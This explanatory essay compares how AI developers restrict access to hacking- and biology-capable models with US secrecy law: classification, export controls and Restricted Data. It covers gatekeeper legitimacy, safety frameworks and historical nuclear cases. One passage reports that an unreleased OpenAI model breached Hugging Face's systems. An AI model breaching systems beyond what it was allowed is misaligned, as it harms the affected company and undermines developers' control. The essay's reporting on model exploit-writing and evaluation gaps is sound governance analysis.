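# Control of dangerous AI capabilities by private companies, compared with state secrecy

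## Dangerous capabilities and the people who control access to them

Private companies now decide who may use some of the most dangerous capabilities of artificial intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers, sell most of their models to anyone with an account. Since early 2026, however, they have limited their strongest computer security tools to customers they have vetted, and Anthropic does the same with some biology tools. Governments have made such decisions for much longer. The United States classifies documents, treats knowledge about nuclear weapons as secret by law and requires licences to export sensitive technology. An official or company that makes these decisions is a gatekeeper, and both kinds of gatekeeper raise much the same questions about what gives them the right to decide, who checks them and how they treat the people they turn away.

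The ability to find flaws in software has caused most of the recent argument. It is a dual-use capability because finding a flaw takes the same work whether the finder plans to report it or to keep it secret and exploit it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of a program for selected defenders, reported that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had in a few weeks found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One was a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed the error.

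Besides finding flaws, security researchers and attackers both write exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw. Researchers often do so to prove that a flaw is real and urgent, while attackers do so to break in. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an account of a test in which Anthropic had its models attack flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already repaired. The older Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

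A company cannot tell defensive from offensive use by reading the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may be preparing a repair, or may have copied the code from a target. The companies have therefore turned to judging the person who asks, as governments do when they decide whom to trust with secrets. This judgment is more pressing because knowledge of a flaw is useful to both attackers and defenders until somebody repairs it. By late May 2026 Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) described checking, reporting and repairing them as the new bottleneck.

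### Four ways of restricting access

Classification restricts information held by the government, usually in documents. Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets the conditions. The government must own, produce or control the information; it must fall into one of eight subject categories; and an authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that its release could reasonably cause. The level rises with the expected damage, from Confidential to Secret to Top Secret. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority may make the original decision to classify. An employee or contractor who mishandles the information can lose access or a job, and some disclosures are crimes under separate statutes such as the Espionage Act of 1917. The first condition matters for AI because a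 company that discovers something dangerous with its own money and model has not, by that alone, produced anything an official can classify.

Restricted Data is a legal category. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. People often call this information "born secret" because Congress restricted it in advance, so no official has to classify it, and it stays restricted until the government removes it from the category. The penalties in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* apply to anyone who passes on such information, whether they hold it "lawfully or unlawfully". Doing so can bring life imprisonment if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign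 nation, and ten years if they only have reason to believe that it will have that effect.

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which of these need a licence, and for which destinations. As well as shipments abroad, the bureau's *Export* rule covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* provision, technology can be released through a conversation or by letting someone see a drawing that reveals it. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department can bar an offender from exporting at all.

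In a restricted-access program, a company offers a service, either a model or a version of it that refuses fewer requests, only to users it has approved. The best-known examples are Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI warns customers that a purchase alone does not guarantee access. A user who breaks the terms has breached a contract and can lose access, but breaking into someone else's computer is still a crime, whatever tool the intruder used.

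These arrangements also differ in whom they bind. The nuclear statute applies to everyone, including a physicist who has never worked for the government. Classification mainly binds people who have agreed to protect the information they see. A company's terms bind only its own customers, so a competitor whose model reaches the same level can decide for itself whether to restrict access. Anthropic wrote in April that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to using them safely. One company's restriction may therefore do little more than provide time for repairs, which is roughly the purpose Anthropic gave for its own.

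### Why a hosted model differs from a secret document

The government can withdraw a security clearance, its finding that a person may be trusted with classified information, but the person still knows any secrets they have read. If classified information leaks, it stays legally classified until an official declassifies it, no matter how many people have read it.

Customers of a hosted model send it questions and get answers, but they never receive the model itself. Its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves, stay on servers run by the company or its cloud partners. The company can therefore decide what to allow request by request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying model; the public version has additional safeguards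 that block or limit it in risky areas. This is similar to releasing a redacted document, except that the company can change what it blocks at any time. The safeguards are imprecise. When Anthropic released the earlier Fable 5 in June, it routed some security and biology questions to a weaker model, and a product manager admitted to Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), that some legitimate security work would be rerouted too.

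The company can also monitor how its models are used. Anthropic by default keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and OpenAI uses automated classifiers to look for signs of suspicious activity. An archivist may know who signed for a secret file, but has no record of what the reader did with it afterwards. This monitoring can expose users' sensitive information to the company. A bank that searches its own systems for weaknesses with a hosted model is sending the model's owner a list of those it hasn't repaired, and has to trust the owner to protect that list. Anthropic is working on an arrangement in which the monitoring runs on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which would ease that worry.

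Finally, a company can switch the service off. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reported that Anthropic suddenly suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for its Glasswing partners on 12 June 2026, in an episode that centred on US export controls. No government could recall a printed report from every reader like this. The same power makes a hosted service risky to depend on. A person who loses a clearance keeps what they have learned, whereas a security team that loses its model may be unable to finish the work it has started.

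A company's control over these capabilities has limits. It can refuse further requests, but it cannot make a user forget a flaw the model has already revealed, and the problem then becomes one of keeping information secret. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters, logs or off switch. Developers who publish a model's weights, making it "open-weight", give up the ability to shut it off as soon as they release it. In February 2026, OpenAI already expected that many models with strong security skills would soon be widely available, some of them open-weight.

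Export law falls between the two cases. Its rules on release apply when a foreign person sees technology or source code. A foreign customer who queries a hosted model sees neither the program nor the weights, but gets much of what makes them valuable. An individual answer might still itself contain controlled technology.

### Questions to ask of any gatekeeper

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others can be expected to accept. An official who classifies a document can trace that right to an elected president, and the nuclear rules come from Congress. A company's right rests on owning the model and being free to choose its customers. That is enough for most products, but less clearly so when the company's choice determines which firms can find their own weaknesses before an attacker does. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to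 Mythos Preview.

In *Claude Mythos*, an opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association, Marcelo Crespo compares Anthropic's restraint with the way societies govern aviation and nuclear power, where safety has to come before large-scale use. The comparison is fair about caution but not about who decides, since an aircraft manufacturer does not certify its own aircraft as airworthy. Acceptance by those left out also matters, and Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off". But Willison's agreement with one decision, on its merits, does not give Anthropic a standing right to make the next one.

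There is also the matter of interest. Mythos 5.2 costs from $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model returns. Axios observed that selective access lets the two companies keep hacking tools from the wrong people and make money from them at once. That need not make their decisions wrong. Still, the executive order forbids officials to classify information in order to "restrain competition" or to avoid embarrassment, and outside general competition law it is hard to find a similar rule for a company choosing among rival security firms. So, of any gatekeeper:

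- Where does its authority come from?
- Did the people who bear the risk, or who have to go without the tool, have a say in the rules?
- Does the gatekeeper profit from the decision?

Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can correct or punish the decider. It is easy to assume that states have it and companies lack it, but the record of classification is poor. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), points out that the system rests almost entirely on executive orders, nuclear information being the main exception, and that courts and Congress have few chances to oversee it. Nobody even knows its present size. The last government-wide count, for 2017, gave 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone carries an existing classification over into a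 new document. The oversight office then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' figures were so unreliable. An elected president at the top of the system has not been enough to make it answerable. The questions that follow are practical ones:

- To whom must the gatekeeper explain itself?
- Can that person or body see the records, including the refusals?
- Can it reverse a decision or impose a penalty?

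Due process is fair procedure for the person affected: notice of the decision, the reasons for it, a chance to reply and an independent review. The executive order offers some of this to people who already hold classified information. They may challenge its status without fear of retribution, before an impartial official or panel, and can then appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. This protects insiders who think a document should not be secret. It does nothing for a person who has been refused a clearance, who needs a different procedure, and an applicant to a company's program is in a position much more like that one. Such an applicant would want to know:

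- Will the gatekeeper say that it has refused, and why?
- Is there a chance to correct a mistake before the decision takes effect, or soon after?
- Does anyone other than the original decider look at the case again?

A gatekeeper can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. A company might answer every rejected applicant within a day and still owe the public no explanation. A government might keep a secret lawfully but offer no procedure to the person the secret harms.

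### Why the comparison is mostly with US law, and a timeline

Most of the comparison is with the United States because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, which US officials can regulate directly, and because American secrecy law has a long public record of statutes, orders and court cases. American nuclear rules are also an unusually pure example of a state claiming control over facts, whoever discovers them. But the companies' choices affect people in other countries too. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing in June 2026 came from more than fifteen countries, where people can't vote in American elections and have no say in the company's decisions.

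- 1 August 1946: The Atomic Energy Act creates the category of Restricted Data.
- 30 August 1954: A new Atomic Energy Act replaces the first and keeps the category.
- November 1976: Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publish the principle of public-key encryption.
- January 2000: The Commerce Department loosens export controls on encryption.
- 29 December 2009: President Barack Obama issues Executive Order 13526 on classification.
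- 5 February 2026: OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing.
- 2 June 2026: President Donald Trump issues the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.
- 12 June 2026: Anthropic suspends access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- 5 December 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI announce that their unreleased models have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and withhold the details.

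## Deciding what is dangerous enough to restrict

US officials decide what is too dangerous to share freely by applying a standard that President Obama issued for the whole government in 2009, which covers subjects from war plans to cryptology. AI companies follow policies that each has written for itself since 2023 and can change.

### How US officials classify information

Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama issued in 2009, still governs classification in the United States. It replaced a 1995 order by Bill Clinton that George W. Bush had amended in 2003, and no later president has replaced it. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises classification. Its director, Michael Thomas, still treats the 2009 order as the source of the rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, published in August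 2026.

An official with classification authority makes the initial decision to classify information. A written delegation of that authority to subordinates must identify them by name or position, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) receives a list of them. Each official must complete annual training, which covers how to avoid unnecessary secrecy. The agency suspends the authority of anyone who misses the training without a waiver.

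The official then checks that the information is the government's to classify and that it belongs to at least one of the eight categories:

- military plans, weapons systems or operations
- information from foreign governments
- intelligence activities, sources or methods, and cryptology
- foreign relations, including confidential sources
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
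- government programs for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities
- vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, infrastructure or plans relating to national security
- weapons of mass destruction

These categories are broad. They would easily cover a newly found flaw in an electricity grid's software or a new method of breaking codes.

Damage is the harder test, because the official must be able to describe the harm that disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to cause. Plain damage makes the information Confidential, serious damage makes it Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret. An official who significantly doubts that secrecy is needed must leave the information unclassified, and one who is unsure which level applies must choose the lower one. But the White House added that the rule on doubt creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

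Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, avoid embarrassment, or hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, however much damage disclosure could do. They also may not use classification to delay the release of information that needs no protection, or classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. Officials who knowingly or negligently break these rules risk reprimand, suspension or removal, but agencies still classify far more than they need to.

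### Why the ownership rule leaves private models out

Much of what AI companies now produce would meet the order's tests for subject and damage, but the ownership rule excludes nearly all of it. The order's definition of "information" covers only what the government owns, controls or produces, or what others produce for it, so it does not include private discoveries.

Suppose a company trains a model with its investors' money, and the model finds a way into the software that runs a city's water supply. An official could not classify the finding, even if they could easily name the category it falls under and describe the damage its disclosure would cause. Other laws, such as export controls, may still restrict what a company does with its findings, as may the rules on Restricted Data if the findings concern nuclear weapons.

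However, the government can classify work it does itself, including the results an agency gets from testing a model lent by a company. The National Security Agency's classified benchmark, part of the June 2026 White House order on AI, is an example of such work. The company still owns the results of its own tests, so it could announce in a press release much the same result that an agency had classified as Secret.

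The order does not define "control", and an official who wanted to apply it to private work would probably start with that word. An agency that held a copy of a model's weights under an agreement with the developer could fairly claim to control that copy. It would have a much weaker claim to control the copy on the developer's servers, which the developer can change, sell or delete without the agency's permission.

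A government contract can give the government power to classify a company's work, depending on what the government buys. If the Defense Department pays a company to search the Navy's software for flaws, the company produces the findings for the government. Contractors who believe their work needs classifying must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide. Contractors who disclose classified information, even through negligence, face sanctions, including loss of access. Records that a contractor keeps also count as government records if the contract puts them under the agency's control.

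An ordinary subscription exposes much less of a company's work to classification. The agency's questions and the answers it receives may be classified, but the company built the underlying model for all its customers. A special version trained at an agency's expense is a harder case. The agency could argue that the company produced the new weights for the government, the company could argue that it had merely adapted its own property, and the wording of the contract would probably settle the matter. A company therefore has some control over how much of its work can be classified, because it can choose which contracts to sign.

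### How companies set their thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework listing the capabilities they consider most dangerous. The frameworks set thresholds, each describing something a model can do. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards, which may include limiting who can use the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses "critical capability levels".

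| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
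| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage; at a higher threshold, replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | None in this policy |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

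The biological thresholds depend largely on how much a model adds to what people could already do. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. For the development of new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with no AI models better than those of 2023. A fixed date matters because if the baseline moved forward every year, each new model would seem to add little to the one before.

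The thresholds leave much to judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and warns that models might greatly strengthen human attackers before the models can automate attacks. It also argues that hacking is a relatively low-stakes danger in hosted models, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse, allowing the company to withdraw the model. This depends on someone noticing the misuse in time, and a single exploit can do a lot of damage before its victims know about it.

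Companies test a model to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests and, when needed, follows them with longer studies by experts. Google DeepMind runs tests designed to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its risk assessments combine test results with arguments about attackers and safeguards.

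A poor test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought this was unlikely to have made it badly underestimate its models. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold for automating AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

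OpenAI faced similar uncertainty in August. After a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, along with expert assessments, the company decided overnight that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Failing to rule out a danger is a lower bar than showing that it exists. The executive order's "reasonably could be expected" test is also precautionary, but it requires the official to describe the harm.

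### Who signs off, and who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Both bodies must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind also leaves the decision to its own governance bodies.

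The chief executives who make these decisions are also responsible for revenue. An official who classifies information may have reasons to protect an agency or a career, but does not usually earn more when secret information is turned into a product.

The companies can also change their standards. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Nobody outside has to agree, but the company must publish each new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect.

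Some of the revisions were small clarifications, but version 3.0, in February 2026, changed the basic promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if others do not. Its reason is that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones might set the pace. That is a serious argument, but it also shows why a voluntary promise is a weak guarantee. Anthropic (2026) itself calls the policy a "voluntary framework" when introducing version 3.0.

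An earlier change was narrower but more awkwardly timed. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps it was, but a company that can loosen a standard just before having to meet it must rely on others trusting its motives.

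OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. It had just concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It had also learned that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company can have good reasons to revise a standard after applying it to real models, but the timing alone doesn't show whether OpenAI is improving the standard or loosening it to allow the model.

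A president can rewrite the classification order without a vote in Congress, so the state standard can also change. But the officials who classify documents cannot rewrite the order. They have to apply its damage test even when they find it inconvenient, whereas the people who apply Anthropic's policy also propose the changes to it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, limits companies' freedom a little by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain material changes, but it leaves most of the framework's content to them. Anthropic addresses that law in a separate compliance framework, which covers cyberattacks even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for them.

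### Claude Mythos Preview under both standards

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release is a useful test of all these rules. The public evidence of danger was mainly the software flaws the model had found, including one in OpenBSD, and its working exploits for Firefox.

An official applying the executive order would first have to decide what to keep secret. The fact that a model is good at hacking is of limited use to an attacker, and Anthropic published it. The list of unrepaired flaws, the exploits and the model's weights are much more dangerous. All three would fit the category for vulnerabilities and capabilities if the affected systems mattered to national security. The official could also easily describe the damage. Someone who could crash any machine running OpenBSD could disable firewalls that protect government networks, and an official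 might well call that serious damage and classify the information as Secret.

The attempt would then fail under the ownership rule, because Anthropic had produced the model and the findings for itself. If a government agency had trained the same model, an official could have classified the flaws, exploits and weights that day, possibly without the public learning that the model existed.

Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold the model on this evidence either. *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, had no threshold for hacking, but stated that the company could take steps such as pausing development whenever it thought them appropriate, even if the policy did not require them. Anthropic announced the restriction on Mythos Preview five days later. The company presented that passage as a clearer statement of a freedom it already had, and there is no need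 to read more into the timing. Still, the best-known restriction on an AI model to date was made at the company's discretion.

OpenAI's framework would have given a firmer answer. A model that finds thousands of unknown flaws and writes working exploits meets the High description almost word for word. It is less clear whether it also meets Critical. The Critical test concerns unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, but developers had already repaired the Firefox flaws. The OpenBSD flaw was unknown and the system was well defended, but the flaw let an attacker crash a machine, not take control of it. Google DeepMind's test would require an estimate of how much more harm attackers would do with the model than without it, which a count of flaws cannot provide.

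### Written reasons and outside checks

The executive order and the three companies' frameworks are public. Agencies apply the order through classification guides, which specify what to keep secret and at what level, but many of these guides are not public. The companies publish their thresholds but often don't specify which test results would cross them.

An official who classifies a document must mark it with a reason, their identity and instructions for declassification. Citing one of the eight categories is enough of a reason. Releasing information that was never secret needs no such justification. The companies' rules mostly require them to justify releasing a model rather than restricting it. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August,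 has more than fifty pages on the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions. But when Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability, its policy did not require it to explain the decision to the public or to the organisations it left out.

Anthropic explained anyway, and at greater length than an official would have. It could equally have said nothing.

Outsiders have some ways to check a classification decision. ISOO can inspect agencies on site and demand reports. A member of the public can request a document under the Freedom of Information Act and go to court if the agency refuses. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, the exemption for secrets covers only material that is "in fact properly classified". An official's decision to classify a document is therefore not enough to justify withholding it, though judges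 usually defer to agencies on whether disclosure would cause damage. The government's own appeals panel is slow. It had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and ISOO traced over half of them to agencies that had missed their deadlines.

The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to a private company's files. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, who see a nearly complete version of a Risk Report. It requires this review only when the public version leaves out important information and the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model that is dangerous only because it can hack would not trigger the requirement, though the trust can ask for a review when the policy does not require one.

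Unlike most secrets, however, a software flaw can be checked independently. Once a company reports it, the people who maintain the software can see whether it is real. This works less well for unrepaired flaws, which are the strongest evidence that a model is dangerous now, because publishing them would help attackers. In the cases that matter most, a company therefore ends up asking the public to believe it, as a classifying official does.

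### The suspicion that danger sells

Critics have long suspected AI companies of advertising their products by calling them dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making it hard for other scientists to reproduce the work. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

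The suspicion is more plausible now that companies sell access to the models they restrict. Claiming that only trusted organisations can safely use a tool makes the tool sound powerful and access to it sound valuable. Warnings of danger may also lead to rules that established companies can afford to follow more easily than new ones. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

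The companies answer that caution costs them business. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most security work, and acknowledged that the filters also catch some harmless programming. In November it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. OpenAI said it publicised its findings about Astra because it owed transparency to the public and to security researchers.

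A six-week delay is a real but modest sacrifice, and it also brought Anthropic news coverage, so it cannot establish the company's motives. The claims about Mythos Preview can be true whatever those motives were, and they differ from the claims about GPT-2, whose danger was a forecast about how people would behave. The OpenBSD flaw was real enough that the system's maintainers, who had no model to sell, repaired it.

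Commercial interest can also lead a company to understate a danger, especially when its model is ready for release and a competitor has just launched one. Unlike the executive order, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks do not list forbidden motives, so either company could restrict a model mainly to make it look valuable without breaking its own rules.

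## Nuclear information that is secret from the moment of discovery

The ownership rule that keeps most private AI findings out of classification does not protect private discoveries about nuclear weapons and energy. The Atomic Energy Act gives the state more control over private discoveries than any other American statute, so it is the natural precedent for treating dangerous AI knowledge the same way.

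### How Restricted Data began

Physicists in the United States began withholding papers on nuclear fission early in 1940, almost two years before the country entered the war. According to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, an admiral at a government meeting that April suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. By June, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing papers before publication. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists also took measurements of graphite, but got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

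In early 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had disappeared from American journals. He concluded from their silence that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb program. The story appears in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations' investigation of how officials applied secrecy rules to private people. The American physicists were in much the same position as an AI company that withholds a model, because they judged the danger themselves without any law assigning them that role.

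The government took over in 1942 with the Manhattan Project, the program to build the atomic bomb, and kept even its existence secret. After the war, Senator Brien McMahon proposed leaving basic nuclear science free and restricting only related technical information, but the Senate committee could not find a workable way to separate the two. News of Soviet spying on nuclear projects in the United States and Canada then made senators more cautious. Secretary of War Robert Patterson also warned them that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on military information that private individuals had discovered.

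Congress therefore restricted the whole subject, but the Senate committee did not expect the protection to last. It wrote in its report that "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over" and that secrecy would protect the country less every day.

### What the definition covers and how information leaves it

The definition of Restricted Data has changed little since 1946. The 1954 Act added the design of weapons and broadened the production of "power" to the production of "energy". Both Acts cover "all data" on their subjects, without specifying whose.

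Quist points out that, because Congress made the restriction in advance, the government has the power to remove information from the category but not to add it. On this reading, a chemist who thinks of a better way to enrich uranium has produced Restricted Data before the government learns of it.

Energy Department officials told Congress in 1980 that the Atomic Energy Act does not forbid possessing Restricted Data, and private researchers do not have to submit their work for clearance. But anyone who invents something useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy must either report it to the department or file a patent application, which the department can inspect.

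The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear program until 1975, to review Restricted Data continuously and release whatever it could publish "without undue risk" to national defence. The Department of Energy now has this duty. The 1946 test was stricter, allowing release only if publication would not harm national defence at all.

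The Energy and Defense departments decide together whether to remove information about the military use of weapons from the Restricted Data category, and the president settles disagreements. The departments can also move such information to Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret but which military personnel can see with their ordinary clearances. They can later return weapon-design information to Restricted Data if they agree that national security requires it, according to a summary of the statute by PolicyRisk.

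### Centrifuges, laser fusion and SILEX

The words "all data" left it unclear whether Congress had meant to cover private work. In a 1947 letter, the attorney general said it probably had, but suggested adding "whatever the source or origin" to remove the doubt. The Commission passed the letter to Congress, which did nothing. For more than a decade the uncertainty hardly mattered, because companies that worked with nuclear secrets got them from the government and accepted its rules in return.

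That changed in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Commission feared that centrifuges would let other countries make bomb material cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. From April 1961 it applied its security conditions to companies with centrifuge permits whether or not they wanted any government data. In 1964 its staff drafted a general rule for private Restricted Data that covered even people who had never taken part in government nuclear work.

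The Commission shelved the rule in 1969, before it ever took effect. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, had doubted in 1965 that Congress would have taken such a drastic step without saying so. When the Commission published a draft for comment in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called the definition's silence "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights, and the American Civil Liberties Union called the rule a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. Even without the rule, Quist records, the Commission asked four companies in the mid-to-late 1960s to stop their private centrifuge research, and all four did.

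Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted the Commission about using lasers to set off fusion in small pellets of fuel. The research might have led to a new source of energy, but it also overlapped with the design of hydrogen bombs. The Commission went back to negotiating contracts that involved no money but gave it a legal basis for controlling what a company disclosed.

Keith Brueckner, the physicist behind the work, applied for a patent on the pellets in July 1970. Three months later the Patent Office issued a secrecy order, which barred him from disclosing the invention, and kept it in force for four years. The office then refused the patent because it considered the pellets a weapon. An appeals court overruled the office in June 1980 because the pellets also had civilian uses, a position the Energy Department supported.

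KMS was not a purely private case, because Brueckner had worked on nuclear weapons. *Interview of Keith Brueckner*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2008), covers Brueckner's knowledge of radiation implosion, a concept from weapons work. An official could reasonably ask whether some of the company's ideas had started inside the government. In the 1970s, the patent filings also led the government to declassify some of its own earliest laser fusion work, according to the science news site Inverse, which drew on an interview with Wellerstein. Other parts stayed secret until a December 1993 decision to release them, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

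The government had no written procedure for private discoveries until 1998. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can now determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The first such decision came on 26 June 2001 and covered parts of SILEX, a process that uses lasers to enrich uranium.

Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, first called SILEX a unique case, then corrected itself. A former head of the Energy Department's classification office remembered that the government had treated some KMS technology as classified, and the office's head at the time mentioned another laser enrichment method. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission had also published a notice telling "any person" who demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to contact it for guidance on classification.

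The 1998 procedure does not fit well with the theory that nuclear information is secret without any official's decision. In practice it is an improvement, because the inventor knows who made the decision and has it in writing. The 1954 Act does not provide compensation for someone whose invention turns out to be Restricted Data, although a government board can make awards for nuclear inventions. By 1980 the board had considered 40 applications.

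### The article on the hydrogen bomb

Most of these companies wanted something from the government, such as a permit or a patent, so they had good reason to cooperate. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons, had no such reason to cooperate.

Morland (2005) described how he worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. In January 1978 he asked a physics seminar in Alabama whether anyone knew the secret, and a student from Oak Ridge, home of a bomb-component factory, gave him a clue. He studied the diagrams in two encyclopedias. The magazine gave him $500 for travel, and he took the public tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components. He also interviewed scientists and showed some of them drawings to see what they would correct. One of them, a Manhattan Project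 veteran at Los Alamos, unwittingly supplied the missing idea while commenting on an encyclopedia's picture.

Morland hoped to make the bomb less mysterious and to test the Atomic Energy Act in court. On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent his article to the Energy Department for fact-checking. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and on 9 March the government obtained a temporary order against publication.

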